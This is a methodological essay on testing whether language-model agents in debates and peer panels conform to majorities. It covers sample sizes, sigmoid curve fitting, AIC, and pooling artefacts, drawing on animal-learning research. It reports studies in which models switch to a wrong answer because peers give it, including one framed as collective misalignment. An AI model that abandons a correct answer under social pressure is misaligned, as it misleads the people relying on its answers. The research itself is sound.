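A modest conformist bias produces a small departure from the copying line. Suppose that 60% of the peers hold an answer. An unbiased copier adopts it with probability 0.600. A moderately conformist model, one with a majority force of 1.5, would adopt it with probability 0.646. To tell them apart, a test conventionally has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call its power. If p₀ is the probability on the copying line and p₁ the conformist one, the number of independent responses needed is approximately

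n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

Here the numerator is about 1.36 and the unrounded difference is 0.0457, so n is about 890. At a peer share of 80%, the same conformist model would adopt the answer with probability 0.858 instead of 0.800, and about 345 responses are enough. Fewer are needed because the gap is wider and because proportions closer to 1 vary less from sample to sample.

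With 200 responses at a peer share of 60%, the test would detect this bias only about one time in four. For Baumann and Starnini, 200 responses per cell were enough because the differences they reported were much larger. Collecting 890 responses at each of eleven shares takes nearly 10,000 queries for one model and one group size. Fitting a single curve to all the shares takes fewer queries, because the responses at every share help determine the curve's shape.

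The calculation assumes that the responses are independent draws from the population the claim is about. Repeated queries on one question meet this assumption if the claim is only about that question. Usually, though, the claim is about a model's behaviour on questions in general, and its responses can vary widely between questions. When one of three contacts had shared the gun-rights post, mistral:7b shared it with probability 0.82, but for each of the other three posts the probability was at most 0.23. The 200 queries per cell estimate each of these probabilities to within a few percentage points, but they don't measure how the model would respond to a fifth post.

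Suppose that at a peer share of 60% the average adoption probability is 0.6, but that it varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. An experimenter can spend 890 queries in several ways:

| Questions | Queries per question | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 890 | 1 | 0.016 |
| 89 | 10 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 89 | 0.065 |

In the last design, the standard error is larger than the 0.046 difference the experiment is supposed to detect. Unlimited queries on the same ten questions would reduce it only to 0.063. Using the same questions at every share helps with comparisons between shares, because a question's lean affects all of them, but it doesn't make the ten questions representative of the rest.

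Repetition is even less useful at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most probable next word. The same prompt should then give the same answer every time, so new information comes only from new questions or from changes to the prompt, such as a different peer order. Kumaran and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 but still asked Gemma 3 12B each of their 2,000 questions only once per condition.

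The analysis also has to account for how the responses are grouped. Hu and Qu warn that their pooled trials are not independent and treat the simple confidence intervals as descriptive only. Hussain and Nielbo compute their intervals by resampling whole models, which suits a claim about models in general. For a claim about one model across questions, the analyst should resample whole questions, keeping all responses to each question together.

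## Fitting the curve and reading the result

After counting how often a model gave answer A at each peer share, the analyst needs to find out whether the response curve is S-shaped and whether it lies above the copying line where A has the majority. In the sigmoid test, an S shape counts as evidence that the curve lies above the line there, but a curve can have either property without the other.

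### The candidate curves

Let x be A's peer share and P the probability that the model answers A. Analysts can choose among four main formulas:

| Curve | Formula | Slope at x = 1/2 | Setting that gives the copying line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | P = a + bx | b | a = 0, b = 1 |
| Boyd and Richerson's rule | P = x + Dx(1 − x)(2x − 1) | 1 + D/2 | D = 0 |
| Power curve | P = x^f / (x^f + (1 − x)^f) | f | f = 1 |
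| Hyperbolic tangent | P = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1], with m = 2x − 1 | β, if h = 0 | none |

The power curve is the one Penndorf and colleagues fitted to the cockatoo data, rewritten in terms of shares. In the last formula, m runs from −1, when no peer gives A, to 1, when all of them do. The function tanh is S-shaped and rises from −1 to 1, and the rest of the formula turns it into a probability. The majority force β sets how steep the curve is, and the prior preference h shifts it sideways.

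Some papers fit a logistic curve instead. This is the same curve in different notation, because ½[tanh(z) + 1] = 1/(1 + e^(−2z)). The log-odds of answering A, ln[P/(1 − P)], are therefore 2β(m + h), a straight line in m. An ordinary logistic regression on m, with intercept a and slope b, gives β = b/2 and h = a/b. A regression on x has a slope of 4β, so comparing steepness between papers requires knowing which variable each one used.

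When h = 0, β is also the slope of the curve at an even split. The slope of tanh at zero is 1, and the formula's halving cancels the doubling that comes from m growing twice as fast as x. The copying line has a slope of 1, so just past one half the curve is above the line if β > 1 and below it if β < 1. The slope of Boyd and Richerson's rule at an even split can't exceed 1.5, its value at D = 1, because a larger D would give probabilities above 1.

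The tanh formula is the only one of the four that can't reproduce the copying line. Even at β = 1 it falls below the line for every majority, giving 77% at a share of 80%. An analyst who wants to test random copying against a more general alternative should use the power curve or the D rule. Both make P exactly 1 when the peers are unanimous, so a single refusal to follow them has probability zero and rules out the whole curve. To prevent this, the analyst has to allow for a small rate of random answers.

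With exactly three scripted peers, you can calculate D without fitting a curve. If the model chooses the majority option with probability P when the peers split two to one, then D = 3P − 2. For example, P = 0.8 gives D = 0.4.

### What an AIC comparison tests

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) for each fitted curve is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the probability of the observed answers with the curve's best-fitting parameter values. Lower scores are better, and the 2k term penalises extra parameters. By convention, a difference of 2 is enough to prefer the curve with the lower score.

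The second zoo experiment shows how little a better S-shaped fit can mean. *Frequency of Behavior Witnessed and Conformity in an Everyday Social Context* fitted a straight line and a cubic, which can bend into an S, to 75 sessions. The line had two parameters and a log-likelihood of −177.13, while the cubic had four and a log-likelihood of −169.88. After a small correction for sample size, the cubic was 10.09 points better. Its fitted shape was an S, which the researchers took as a sign of slight "hyper-conformity", their word for adopting a majority's behaviour at a rate above the majority's share.

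Their card counts, added up across the three sets of display cards, tell against that reading:

| Text on display | Cards analysed | Cards with text | Majority on display | Visitors who followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 278 | 36% | Drawing, 100% | 64% |
| 25% | 261 | 50% | Drawing, 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 261 | 67% | None | – |
| 75% | 262 | 81% | Text, 75% | 81% |
| 100% | 282 | 81% | Text, 100% | 81% |

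Visitors exceeded the copying line for only one of the four majorities, text at 75%, and they already preferred writing. Averaged over the two 75% majorities, they followed the display 66% of the time. A tanh curve fitted to these counts has β and h both near 0.55, well below the boundary at 1. The researchers doubted the bend because *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity* (Claidière, Bowler and Whiten, 2012) had reported a small bend in the opposite direction.

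The straight line in such a comparison takes whatever slope best fits the data, so it usually isn't the copying line. When a sigmoid fits better, as it did for the great tits, the analyst learns that the response is curved, but still has to check where the points lie relative to the copying line.

AIC also treats every response as independent, so ten identical answers from a model at temperature 0 inflate the AIC difference about tenfold without adding information.

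### S-shaped and still below the copying line

The gap between the two properties is easy to calculate from the formulas. These are the adoption probabilities with no prior preference:

| Majority's peer share | tanh, β = 0.8 | tanh, β = 1.5 | Boyd and Richerson, D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 65% | 65% |
| 80% | 72% | 86% | 90% |
| 90% | 78% | 92% | 97% |
| 95% | 81% | 94% | 99% |
| 100% | 83% | 95% | 100% |

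The β = 0.8 curve is a true S, but it stays below the copying line for every majority. For example, the agent adopts an 80% majority's answer only 72% of the time. By the usual definition, this agent has no conformist bias, yet AIC would still favour the S with enough data. The best straight line through the curve differs from it by at most 1.6 percentage points at the eleven shares spaced a tenth apart, so about 1,100 responses at each share would give the S an expected AIC advantage of 10 points.

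At β = 1.5, the agent adopts a moderate majority's answer with a probability higher than the majority's share. But its curve meets the copying line again at a share of about 0.93 and stays below it at higher shares. A tanh curve with h = 0 never reaches 1, so the formula forces a shortfall at unanimity whatever the agent does. The shortfall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent resists near-unanimous groups, and the analyst should check the raw counts near unanimity before interpreting it.

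AIC can also miss a real conformist bias. Between shares of 0.3 and 0.7, the β = 1.5 curve is almost a straight line with a slope of about 1.34. If an experiment only tests shares in that range, AIC could easily favour the straight line, even though the agent adopts every majority's answer at a rate higher than that majority's share.

It is better to measure the excess directly, by subtracting each majority share from the rate at which the model gave the majority's answer at that share. The design for this gives each answer the majority equally often. Resampling whole questions then gives an interval for the excess. The definition of conformist bias requires a positive excess, whichever curve fits best.

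A threshold alone does not show how steep the curve is. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids sampling noise by calculating adoption probabilities from the model's own scores for the words ADOPT and DECLINE, with 0 to 10 of its 10 peers having accepted a claim. It then summarises each curve by the number of peers at which the probability crosses one half. But when h = 0, the curves for β = 0.8 and β = 1.5 cross one half at the same number of peers, so this summary cannot distinguish them.

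How non-answers are handled also affects β. When mistral:7b declined to take a position, Baumann and Starnini repeated the query, and after five consecutive non-answers they drew YES or NO at random. This is a reasonable way to avoid favouring either answer, but random draws pull the curve toward one half. If random draws made up 10% of the decisions at every share, a true slope of 1.05 would be measured as 0.945, on the other side of the boundary.

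### Majority-following in ten language models

The tanh formula without h comes from De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's study in which agents chose between "k" and "z". They first posted it in 2024, and *Science Advances* published it in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale*, according to the University of Konstanz press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*.

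In the main experiment, 50 agents ran on the same model, and half started with each opinion. At each step the program picked one agent at random and showed it a list of the other 49 agents' current opinions. The agent did not see its own opinion or any earlier step, and the prompt did not tell it to agree. Because the agent had only this list to base its answer on, the resulting curve is nearly as clean as one from scripted peers, even though the group was live.

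De Marzo and colleagues measured P for ten models and found that the formula fitted nine of them well. The GPT-4 models, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus had pronounced S-curves, and Claude 3 Haiku had a weaker one. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, went somewhat against the majority when the majority was small, which no positive β can reproduce. De Marzo omits this exception when he tells Dolan (2026, *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*) that every model the team tested followed the same law.

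When the researchers plotted P against βm instead of m, the nine curves fell on top of one another. This "collapse" shows that one formula describes all nine, but it follows automatically once the formula fits each model. The rescaling also removes differences in steepness, so an agent with β = 0.8 and an agent with β = 3 fall on the same curve, though only the second has a conformist bias. The evidence for conformity therefore has to come from the separate values of β.

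Some of those values can be calculated from the researchers' estimates of the group size at which agreement becomes impractical. They define this size, N, by β = ½ ln N and put it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, which implies a β of about 1.7 and 2.2 in groups of those sizes. At these values, Llama would adopt a 60% majority's opinion 66% of the time, and GPT-4o would do so 71% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above 3.5 in a group of 1,000, so its rate would be above 80%. These models were therefore conformist in the strict sense, at least when choosing between two meaningless letters.

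Most models had a lower β in larger groups, which might be because they miscounted long lists. To check this, the researchers gave them strings of k's and z's and asked for the most frequent letter. In the harder version, where each letter made up 40% to 60% of the string, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 84% of the time for 51 letters and 80% for 501. GPT-4 Turbo was right 74% and 75% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo could therefore count at least as well as GPT-4 Turbo, which followed majorities far more closely, and neither model was much less accurate on longer strings.

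This makes poor counting an unlikely cause of a low β. De Marzo and colleagues attribute the difference to the social nature of the original prompt, but the control doesn't isolate that because it changed the question as well as the setting. The control asked for the most common letter, while the original prompt asked which opinion the agent wanted to support. A high β doesn't establish deference either, because an agent with no other basis for choosing loses nothing by going along with the list, although De Marzo described the task to Dolan as conformity "in its purest form".

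The curve also depended on the prompt's wording. Two of five prompts gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve that the formula didn't fit, and one had a similar but smaller effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newest of the ten models tested dates from June 2024, so the values of β describe only those versions, not their successors.

A later study, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), found a different effect of group size in newer models. As the group grew from 20 to 500 agents, β stayed level or rose slightly for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini. The study also used real opinions, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels, so either the models or the subject matter could explain the difference.

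*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) gives a formula consistent with the newer result. Each message's effect on the log-odds is proportional to 1/(1 + γk), where k is the number of messages the agent receives and γ is a fitted constant. At a fixed peer share, the net number of messages on the majority's side grows in proportion to k, so the steepness of the response curve is proportional to k/(1 + γk). This steepness rises with group size and then levels off, so a given majority share has more effect in a larger group even though each message has less.

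### What a prior preference does to the verdict

In a later study, De Marzo and colleagues added h to the formula because the models were biased toward some opinions. They fitted β and h separately for each combination of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and the formula described almost all the combinations well.

The preference h has the same units as m. A preference of h = 0.2 has the same effect as moving a tenth of the peers to the favoured answer, and it puts the midpoint of the curve at a share of 0.4 instead of 0.5. An analyst who examines only one answer can therefore misjudge an agent. For example, an agent with β = 0.8 and h = 0.3 adopts a 60% majority's answer 69% of the time when it favours that answer and 46% of the time when it favours the other one. The first figure alone suggests a conformist, but the average of the two is 57.5%, which is below the copying line.

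A preference can also hide a steep response. With β = 1.5 and h = 0.6, the agent follows a 60% majority 92% of the time when the majority gives the answer the agent favours, and 23% of the time when it gives the other. The average, 57%, is below the copying line, even though this agent is as sensitive to its peers as one that learns by Boyd and Richerson's rule at full strength. So when h is large, β above 1 does not guarantee that the agent will be above the copying line.

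The formula gives the exact limit. For β above 1, some majority for the disfavoured answer will win the agent over more often than its share predicts only if the size of h is less than

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At β = 1.5 the limit is only 0.14. An agent at that limit leans about 60 to 40 toward its favourite when its peers are evenly split, so even a mild preference can keep it below the line for every majority on the other side. At β = 2.2 the limit rises to 0.31.

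De Marzo and colleagues derived the same expression to predict when a group can stay stuck on the opinion its members disfavour, so their results can also be read as a sigmoid test. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Those pairs pass the stricter test, because the fitted curve exceeds the copying line for some majorities on either side. On the other pairs, the curve exceeds the line only for majorities holding the favoured opinion, if at all, and the preference itself may be responsible.

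An analyst should also compare h with the model's answers when the prompt lists no peers. The formula defines h by the model's behavior when peers are evenly split, which is a different prompt from one with no peers. If the two results differ, the list of peers has changed the model's preference in a way that the peer share doesn't capture.

### Differences between questions and models

A single curve fitted to all the data assumes that every question and every model has the same β and h. Soffer and colleagues found otherwise when they replaced some of the seven peers who gave the wrong answer with allies who gave the correct one. These are the rates at which models switched to the wrong answer:

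| Allies among seven peers | Small models (up to 4 billion parameters) | Large models (27 billion or more) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.3% |

The small models barely responded until the wrong answer was close to losing its majority, while the large ones responded to the first ally, so a pooled curve would describe neither group. The small models' rate also levels off near 28%, whereas a tanh curve with one β and one h would keep climbing as the wrong answer's share approached 1. The plateau could occur if the models keep their own answer on most questions and follow the majority on the others.

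How much a model conforms also depends on the subject. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), conformity in education scenarios ranged from 49% for GPT-4o-mini to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B, but every model exceeded 84% in social and workplace scenarios. A single correction for a model's conformity would therefore not work for both kinds of scenario.

A multilevel model handles such differences by fitting all the data together while letting the curve vary. For question q and language model j, the log-odds of answering A are

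(a + a_q + a_j + a_qj) + (b + b_q + b_j + b_qj) m.

The first bracket holds the preference and the second holds the response to peers. The averages are a and b, and the terms with subscripts are how far each question, language model and combination of the two departs from those averages. The fit estimates how widely these departures vary and pulls the estimates for poorly measured questions toward the average. Researchers also use this method to study people. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* fitted a model of this family to whether participants followed a majority of human or AI advisers. A sigmoid test would also need the peer share as a predictor.

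The analyst should put the departures on a and b rather than directly on h, because h = a/b becomes unstable when b is close to zero. For a model that always answers "yes" whatever its peers say, the intercept is large, the slope is zero and h has no finite value. If the study covers only three or four language models, the analyst should estimate a separate average curve for each, because that is too few to estimate how models in general vary. The curves for individual questions can still vary around each model's average.

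The meaning of the averages also depends on which answer counts as A. If the analyst assigns the label at random for each question, the average intercept should be near zero, and the scatter of the a_q terms measures how strong the preferences are. If A is always the correct answer, the average intercept mostly measures how much the model knows.

The estimate b/2 is β for a typical question, and it can differ considerably from the slope of the pooled data. Suppose β is 1.5 on every question, but h is 0.6 on half of them and −0.6 on the other half. The average of the two curves has a slope of only 0.73 at an even split, so an analyst who ignored differences between questions would conclude that the model is less responsive than a random copier. But reporting only β = 1.5 would suggest that the model adopts majority answers more often than their share, which isn't true on average. A paper should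 therefore report the typical β along with the average excess over the copying line, calculated from the predicted curves for all the questions.

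## Sigmoids produced by pooling, preferences and unequal influence

Pooling questions can make a model look less responsive than it is. It can also produce an S-shaped curve from learners that have no conformist bias. Biologists have argued about this since 2016, when simulations by Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues started the debate. The group defends those simulations in *Reply to ‘Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission’* (2018).

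In each run, 100 simulated individuals started with behaviour A or B, chosen at random. They took turns meeting a demonstrator and copying it or not, until everyone behaved alike or 10,000 encounters had passed. The researchers ran each of ten copying rules 1,000 times. For each rule, they pooled the runs, plotted the probability of copying a behaviour against its current frequency, and used AIC to compare a sigmoid fit with a straight-line fit.

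| Copying rule | Conformist by design? | AIC advantage of the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Take the majority among three random individuals | Yes | 258.13 |
| Copy anyone, but the less-liked behaviour only 20% of the time | No | 199.65 |
| Copy a random member of a fixed group of five | No | 169.58 |
| Respond to the whole population by Boyd and Richerson's rule, D = 1 | Yes | 154.12 |
| Six others, including random copying | No | None (the line fitted better) |

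Both false positives scored higher than one of the two truly conformist rules, so a large AIC advantage doesn't help to distinguish false positives from conformity. Acerbi and van Leeuwen point out that researchers can discount the six rules that tested negative as explanations of a sigmoid. In one of these rules, an individual usually keeps its own behaviour and sometimes copies somebody at random, which plausibly describes a stubborn agent in a debate.

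### A preference for one answer

Each run of the preference simulation began with a randomly chosen favourite behaviour. Everyone copied the favourite whenever they met it, and copied the other behaviour with a probability of 0.2.

Smaldino and colleagues explained the resulting curve by separating the runs that favoured A from those that favoured B. Each set gave a straight line, with a slope of 1 when A was the favourite and 0.2 when B was. Because the favourite almost always spread from its 50% start, frequencies of A above 50% came almost entirely from runs that favoured A, and frequencies below 50% from runs that favoured B. The pooled plot therefore follows the shallow line up to 50% and then jumps to the steep one, and a fitted sigmoid smooths over that jump. The probability of copying A is 8% when 40% of the population shows it, and 60% when 60% does.

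When Smaldino and colleagues started the runs at every frequency from 0% to 100%, the S-shaped curve disappeared. The runs for each favourite still gave a straight line, and the two sets of runs together gave a curve that bent only upward. The researchers also argue that an even start is unrealistic, because a new behaviour normally spreads from a single innovator.

They also object to what the simulations counted as copying. An individual that showed A, met B and kept A did not count as adopting A, although an observer would have seen it perform A. They wrote a formula that includes such cases. Let p be the frequency of A, r the fraction of learners that prefer A, and q the probability of adopting the less-liked behaviour on meeting it. After simplification, a learner ends up with A with probability

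P = p + (1 − q)(2r − 1)p(1 − p).

If everyone prefers A, the curve lies above the copying line at every frequency and is not S-shaped. If half prefer A and half prefer B, the last term is zero and the curve coincides with the copying line.

Boyd and Richerson's conformist rule is p + D(2p − 1)p(1 − p). The two formulas differ only in that one has r where the other has p, so they are identical, with D = 1 − q, if the fraction preferring A equals the frequency of A. With q = 0.2, learners that meet one individual at a time and never count anybody would then produce a conformist curve with D = 0.8.

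Acerbi and van Leeuwen accept that their S-shaped curve depends on pooling, but call this "a feature of our model, not a bug". They say researchers also pool groups, as in the great tit experiment, where each sub-population had its own tradition. They also defend starting with the two behaviours equally common, because several studies tested animals that had already learned one or the other. They leave open what a preference would do if the behaviours spread from only a few individuals.

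In a debate, agents that run on the same model usually favour the same answer to a question, and that answer usually has the majority after the first round. Preferences and frequencies therefore tend to match, so r rises with p across a set of questions. Deciding at random which answer to call A doesn't remove this correlation. It only makes the false S-curve symmetrical, as the random choice of a favourite did in the simulation.

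The preferences can be strong. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* found that models conformed readily to an answer close to their own output, but hardly at all to a distant one. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert assigned Gemini 1.5 Flash a previous answer of "Yes" or "No" and varied how many of ten peers disagreed with it. These are the levels of disagreement at which half of its replies switched:

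| Type of question | From Yes to No | From No to Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 85% | 63% |
| Opinions | 80% | 62% |
| Beliefs | 69% | 68% |
| Intentions | 77% | 84% |
| Attitudes | 63% | 93% |

On attitude questions, the model still answered "No" more than half the time when 90% of its peers said "Yes". GPT-4o-mini, tested on a subset of the questions, typically switched its answer when only 40% to 50% of its peers disagreed. The curve differs between the two models, and for one of them it also differs between the two directions.

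Pooling also hides how abruptly the model responds to any one question. Each threshold in the table comes from a curve averaged over three framings of the question. For attitudes, the No-to-Yes threshold was 72% in one framing and 95% in the other two. Sudden switches at different thresholds can average out to a fairly smooth S.

To cancel the effect of the model's preference, the analyst can have scripted peers give each answer the majority equally often on every question. The model then favours A in half of the trials at each share, so r is always one half and the preference cancels in the formula above. The analyst should also plot favoured and disfavoured answers separately, and each model separately. If an S appears in the pooled plot but in none of the separate ones, pooling produced it.

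Shuffling the option letters is worthwhile, but it only cancels a preference for particular letters, such as A or C. The model still favours the answer it believes is correct, whichever letter that answer is given. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) shuffled the letters in *The Cost of Consensus*, which used multiple-choice questions in debates among ten copies of one model.

### A few influential peers

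In the subgroup simulation, everyone copied a random member of the same group of five, including the five themselves. Random copying in such a small group soon makes it unanimous by chance, and the rest of the population comes to match it later. In the meantime, only 70% of the population might have A while all five demonstrators do, so anyone who copies is certain to get A. The pooled curve is therefore flat near both ends and steep in the middle.

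Smaldino and colleagues reproduced this result. The curve stayed S-shaped when they varied the starting frequency, and lost its lower bend only when A always started rare. They accept this as a real but narrow exception, since the sigmoid fit better than the line only in populations of at most 100 with at most five demonstrators. They argue that a habit of copying adult males would normally involve too many demonstrators, and that field researchers should be able to notice if everyone copies one or two dominant animals. Acerbi and colleagues reply that small groups with a few leaders are common in animal research, and that many, if not all, conformity studies had not ruled out this explanation.

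Debate groups are well within those limits. A group of five agents cannot have more than five demonstrators, and a population of 20 in the original simulations still produced a sigmoid when a fifth of its members were demonstrators.

A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a learner has four peers, and each first picks A or B with equal probability. One peer is a hub, perhaps because its name comes first in every prompt. In the next round, each of the other three copies the hub with probability 1/2 and otherwise keeps its answer. The learner then reads all four answers and copies the hub.

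| Peers giving A | Learner gives A, if the others chose independently | Learner gives A, if the others may have copied the hub |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 4% |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 96% |
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% |

The learner behaves the same way in both columns, regardless of how many peers agree. When the others chose independently, its results fall on the copying line. When they may have copied the hub, a majority of three is a good sign of what the hub said, so the learner adopts a three-quarters majority's answer 96% of the time, more than the 84% that Boyd and Richerson's rule gives at full strength.

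Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, study the same problem in larger groups. They distinguish the peers whose messages reach an agent from the peers that influence it. Each source gets a score based on its exposure and its standing in the network, and its influence is proportional to that score raised to the power 1/w, where w is an "attention width". A source with twice another's score has twice the influence when w = 1 and about ten times as much when w = 0.3.

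They prove that if attention is narrow enough and one pair of agents dominates, the group's estimate is worth at most eight independent opinions, however many agents take part. But in their experiments they set the width of attention themselves, by choosing which peers appeared in each prompt. The results therefore show how concentrated influence affects a group of language models, but not how much the models concentrate influence on their own.

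There is direct evidence that models don't weigh all peers equally. *When Order Matters* deals with first-speaker bias in debates where agents speak in turn. *When Order Matters* (2026) also cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which viewpoints placed later in the prompt had more influence on the outcome. Soffer and colleagues found large effects of group labels. In one comparison, six of seven peers gave the same wrong answer and the seventh gave the correct one, so the wrong answer's peer share was always 6/7:

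| Label on the wrong majority | Label on the correct peer | Models that switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | Other group | 21.4% |
| Model's own group | Model's own group | 16.4% |
| Other group | Other group | 8.3% |
| Other group | Model's own group | 5.2% |

The adoption rate varied fourfold while the share of peers giving the answer stayed the same. Even arbitrary group labels affected the rate, as a model assigned to "Group Blue" adopted a wrong answer in 16.4% of trials when a unanimous blue majority gave it and in 4.2% when a unanimous green majority did. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these differences.

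In contrast, *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* found that, across eight models, conformity to a stated norm did not depend systematically on the authority behind it. Average conformity ranged only from 80% to 88%, and models conformed about as often when told that a few people had casually mentioned the norm as when an executive ordered it. However, rates this high leave little room for authority to increase conformity, and the authority behind a norm isn't quite the same as the influence of one peer's vote among several.

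The experimenter should shuffle names and group labels, as well as positions, independently of the answers. An agent that copies one influential peer will then fall on the copying line. A more direct check is to keep the split at three against one and rotate which peer dissents. If only the peer share matters, this should make no difference.

For a recorded debate, the analyst can replace the peer share with a separate term for each peer:

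log-odds of answering A = a + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄,

where s is 1 if that peer gives A and −1 if it gives B. Roughly equal weights mean that the number of peers matters more than their identity, and one dominant weight indicates a hub. But if the other peers have already copied the hub, they seldom disagree with it, and the data may be unable to separate the weights. Scripted peers can disagree as often as the experiment requires.

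### Earlier rounds and the learner's own vote

Third, the critics object to counting one individual's repetitions toward the majority. Van Leeuwen, Kendal and colleagues (2015), in *Conformity and its look-a-likes*, pointed out that these repetitions add no independent experience. Van Leeuwen, Acerbi and colleagues (2016), in *A reappreciation of ‘conformity’*, then showed that counting behaviours rather than individuals could create a false sigmoid.

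In their simulation, one random individual copied another at each step. The copying probability was a straight line when plotted against the fraction of individuals currently showing a behaviour, but a sigmoid when plotted against the behaviour's share of everything the population had done since the start. Once behaviour A has taken over, anyone who copies is certain to get A, but the running total still includes the B's from the early steps, so the plot might show a copying probability of 100% at a frequency of 85%. The result was the same when individuals started with no behaviour and invented A or B at a declining rate.

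Smaldino and colleagues answer that no animal is likely to consult the entire history. When they counted only the last ten behaviours, the straight line was again the better fit, and it remained so until the window exceeded about 2,000 behaviours. Acerbi and colleagues reply that 2,000 isn't many. In the great tit study, 367 birds each had an average of six earlier solutions to observe, which makes 2,202 observations.

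That product is the total for all the birds, but the artefact depends on how far back each bird's share reaches. The average great tit's share reached back six solutions, so Smaldino and colleagues seem to be right on this point. Acerbi and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that counting individuals and counting behaviours can give different majorities. In one control sub-population of the same study, most solutions were of one type while most birds used the other.

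For language models, a window covering the whole history is realistic, because many debate programs leave every earlier round in the prompt. Suppose a learner's four peers split 2–2 in the first round, 3–1 for A in the second and 4–0 in the third. All four peers now favor A, but only nine of the twelve messages support it. An agent that copies the latest answer of a randomly chosen peer is certain to say A. When its probability of saying A is plotted against the share of messages supporting A, it lies 25 percentage points above the copying line.

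The analyst should compute the peer share from each peer's latest answer. The experimenter can also show agents only the latest round, as Bertalanič and Fortuna did. If the full transcript must stay in the prompt, the agent may be responding to old messages, so the fit should include both the current peer share and the share of all messages. Scripted transcripts can make the two shares differ often enough to estimate both effects.

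Smaldino and colleagues also found a smaller fault that is more serious in a debate. The simulated individuals could pick themselves as demonstrators, and their own past behaviour counted toward the frequency. This hardly matters among 100 individuals, but it does among five. If five agents each choose A or B at random and one of them never changes its answer, that agent's response curve against its four peers' answers is flat at 50%, as it should be. The curve becomes exactly the copying line if the agent's own answer is included in the share. When three of the five hold A, for instance, the chance that this agent is one of them is 60%. The peer share must therefore leave out the learner's own answer, or an agent that ignores everyone will look like a random copier.

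### What each side concedes

Acerbi and van Leeuwen call the criticism "formally correct". They accept that the preference result needed pooled runs and an even start, that the subgroup result needs a small group, and that a limited time window is sensible. Smaldino and colleagues accept that copying a fixed subgroup can produce a sigmoid. They also say they can't be certain that a population-level sigmoid always indicates conformist transmission, and call such curves a somewhat crude tool for studying individual strategies.

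They still disagree about the burden of proof. Smaldino and colleagues would treat conformity as "a highly probable antecedent" of a sigmoid until someone shows otherwise. Acerbi and colleagues would use population curves mainly to exclude explanations, and would accept conformity only after ruling out the alternatives.

Smaldino and colleagues have good replies to the preference and counting objections for wild animals, but those replies rely on new behaviours starting with one innovator and on observers seeing only recent events. In a debate, every agent has an answer from the first round, and the transcript may preserve the whole exchange. The group is also small enough to fall under the exception that Smaldino and colleagues concede. An S-shaped curve from recorded debates therefore needs the caution that Acerbi and colleagues recommend. A randomised experiment with scripted peers needs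 less caution, because the experimenter has removed these alternative explanations.

### Easy and hard questions

A live debate can also produce a response curve even if the agents don't influence each other. Peers that run on the same model agree most on the questions where the learner would have given the same answer anyway.

Bertalanič and Fortuna, for example, report that agents adopted the most common peer answer at rates of up to 85.5%. Since all ten agents in a team ran on the same model, the most common answer was also the one each agent was most likely to produce alone. The rate alone therefore doesn't measure how much the peers influenced the agents' answers.

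Suppose a model answers A to a question with probability p. In a large group of its copies, the share of peers answering A will be close to p. If an agent answers a second time without seeing its peers' answers, it again says A with probability p. Over many questions with different values of p, the agents' answers will fall close to the copying line, even though no agent has copied another.

Now suppose that answering again makes the model lean further toward its likelier answer. As an illustration, let the second answer follow the squares of the original probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. If p is 0.70, the probability of A becomes

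0.70² / (0.70² + 0.30²) = 0.49 / 0.58 = 0.845.

| Peer share of A, equal to p | Probability of A on the second answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 84.5% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

This is the power curve with f = 2, so an analyst would find a strong conformist bias in agents that never communicated. The squaring rule is invented for the example, but any tendency for second answers to be more consistent than first ones would bend the curve in the same direction.

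In small groups the peer share is a noisier estimate of p, which flattens the curve. Suppose the model leans 70 to 30 toward A on half the questions and 70 to 30 toward B on the other half, and each learner has four peers. With the same squaring rule and no exchange, the learner gives A 50% of the time when its peers are evenly split, 74% when three say A and 82% when all four do. The analyst would probably conclude that the agent copies its peers roughly at random.

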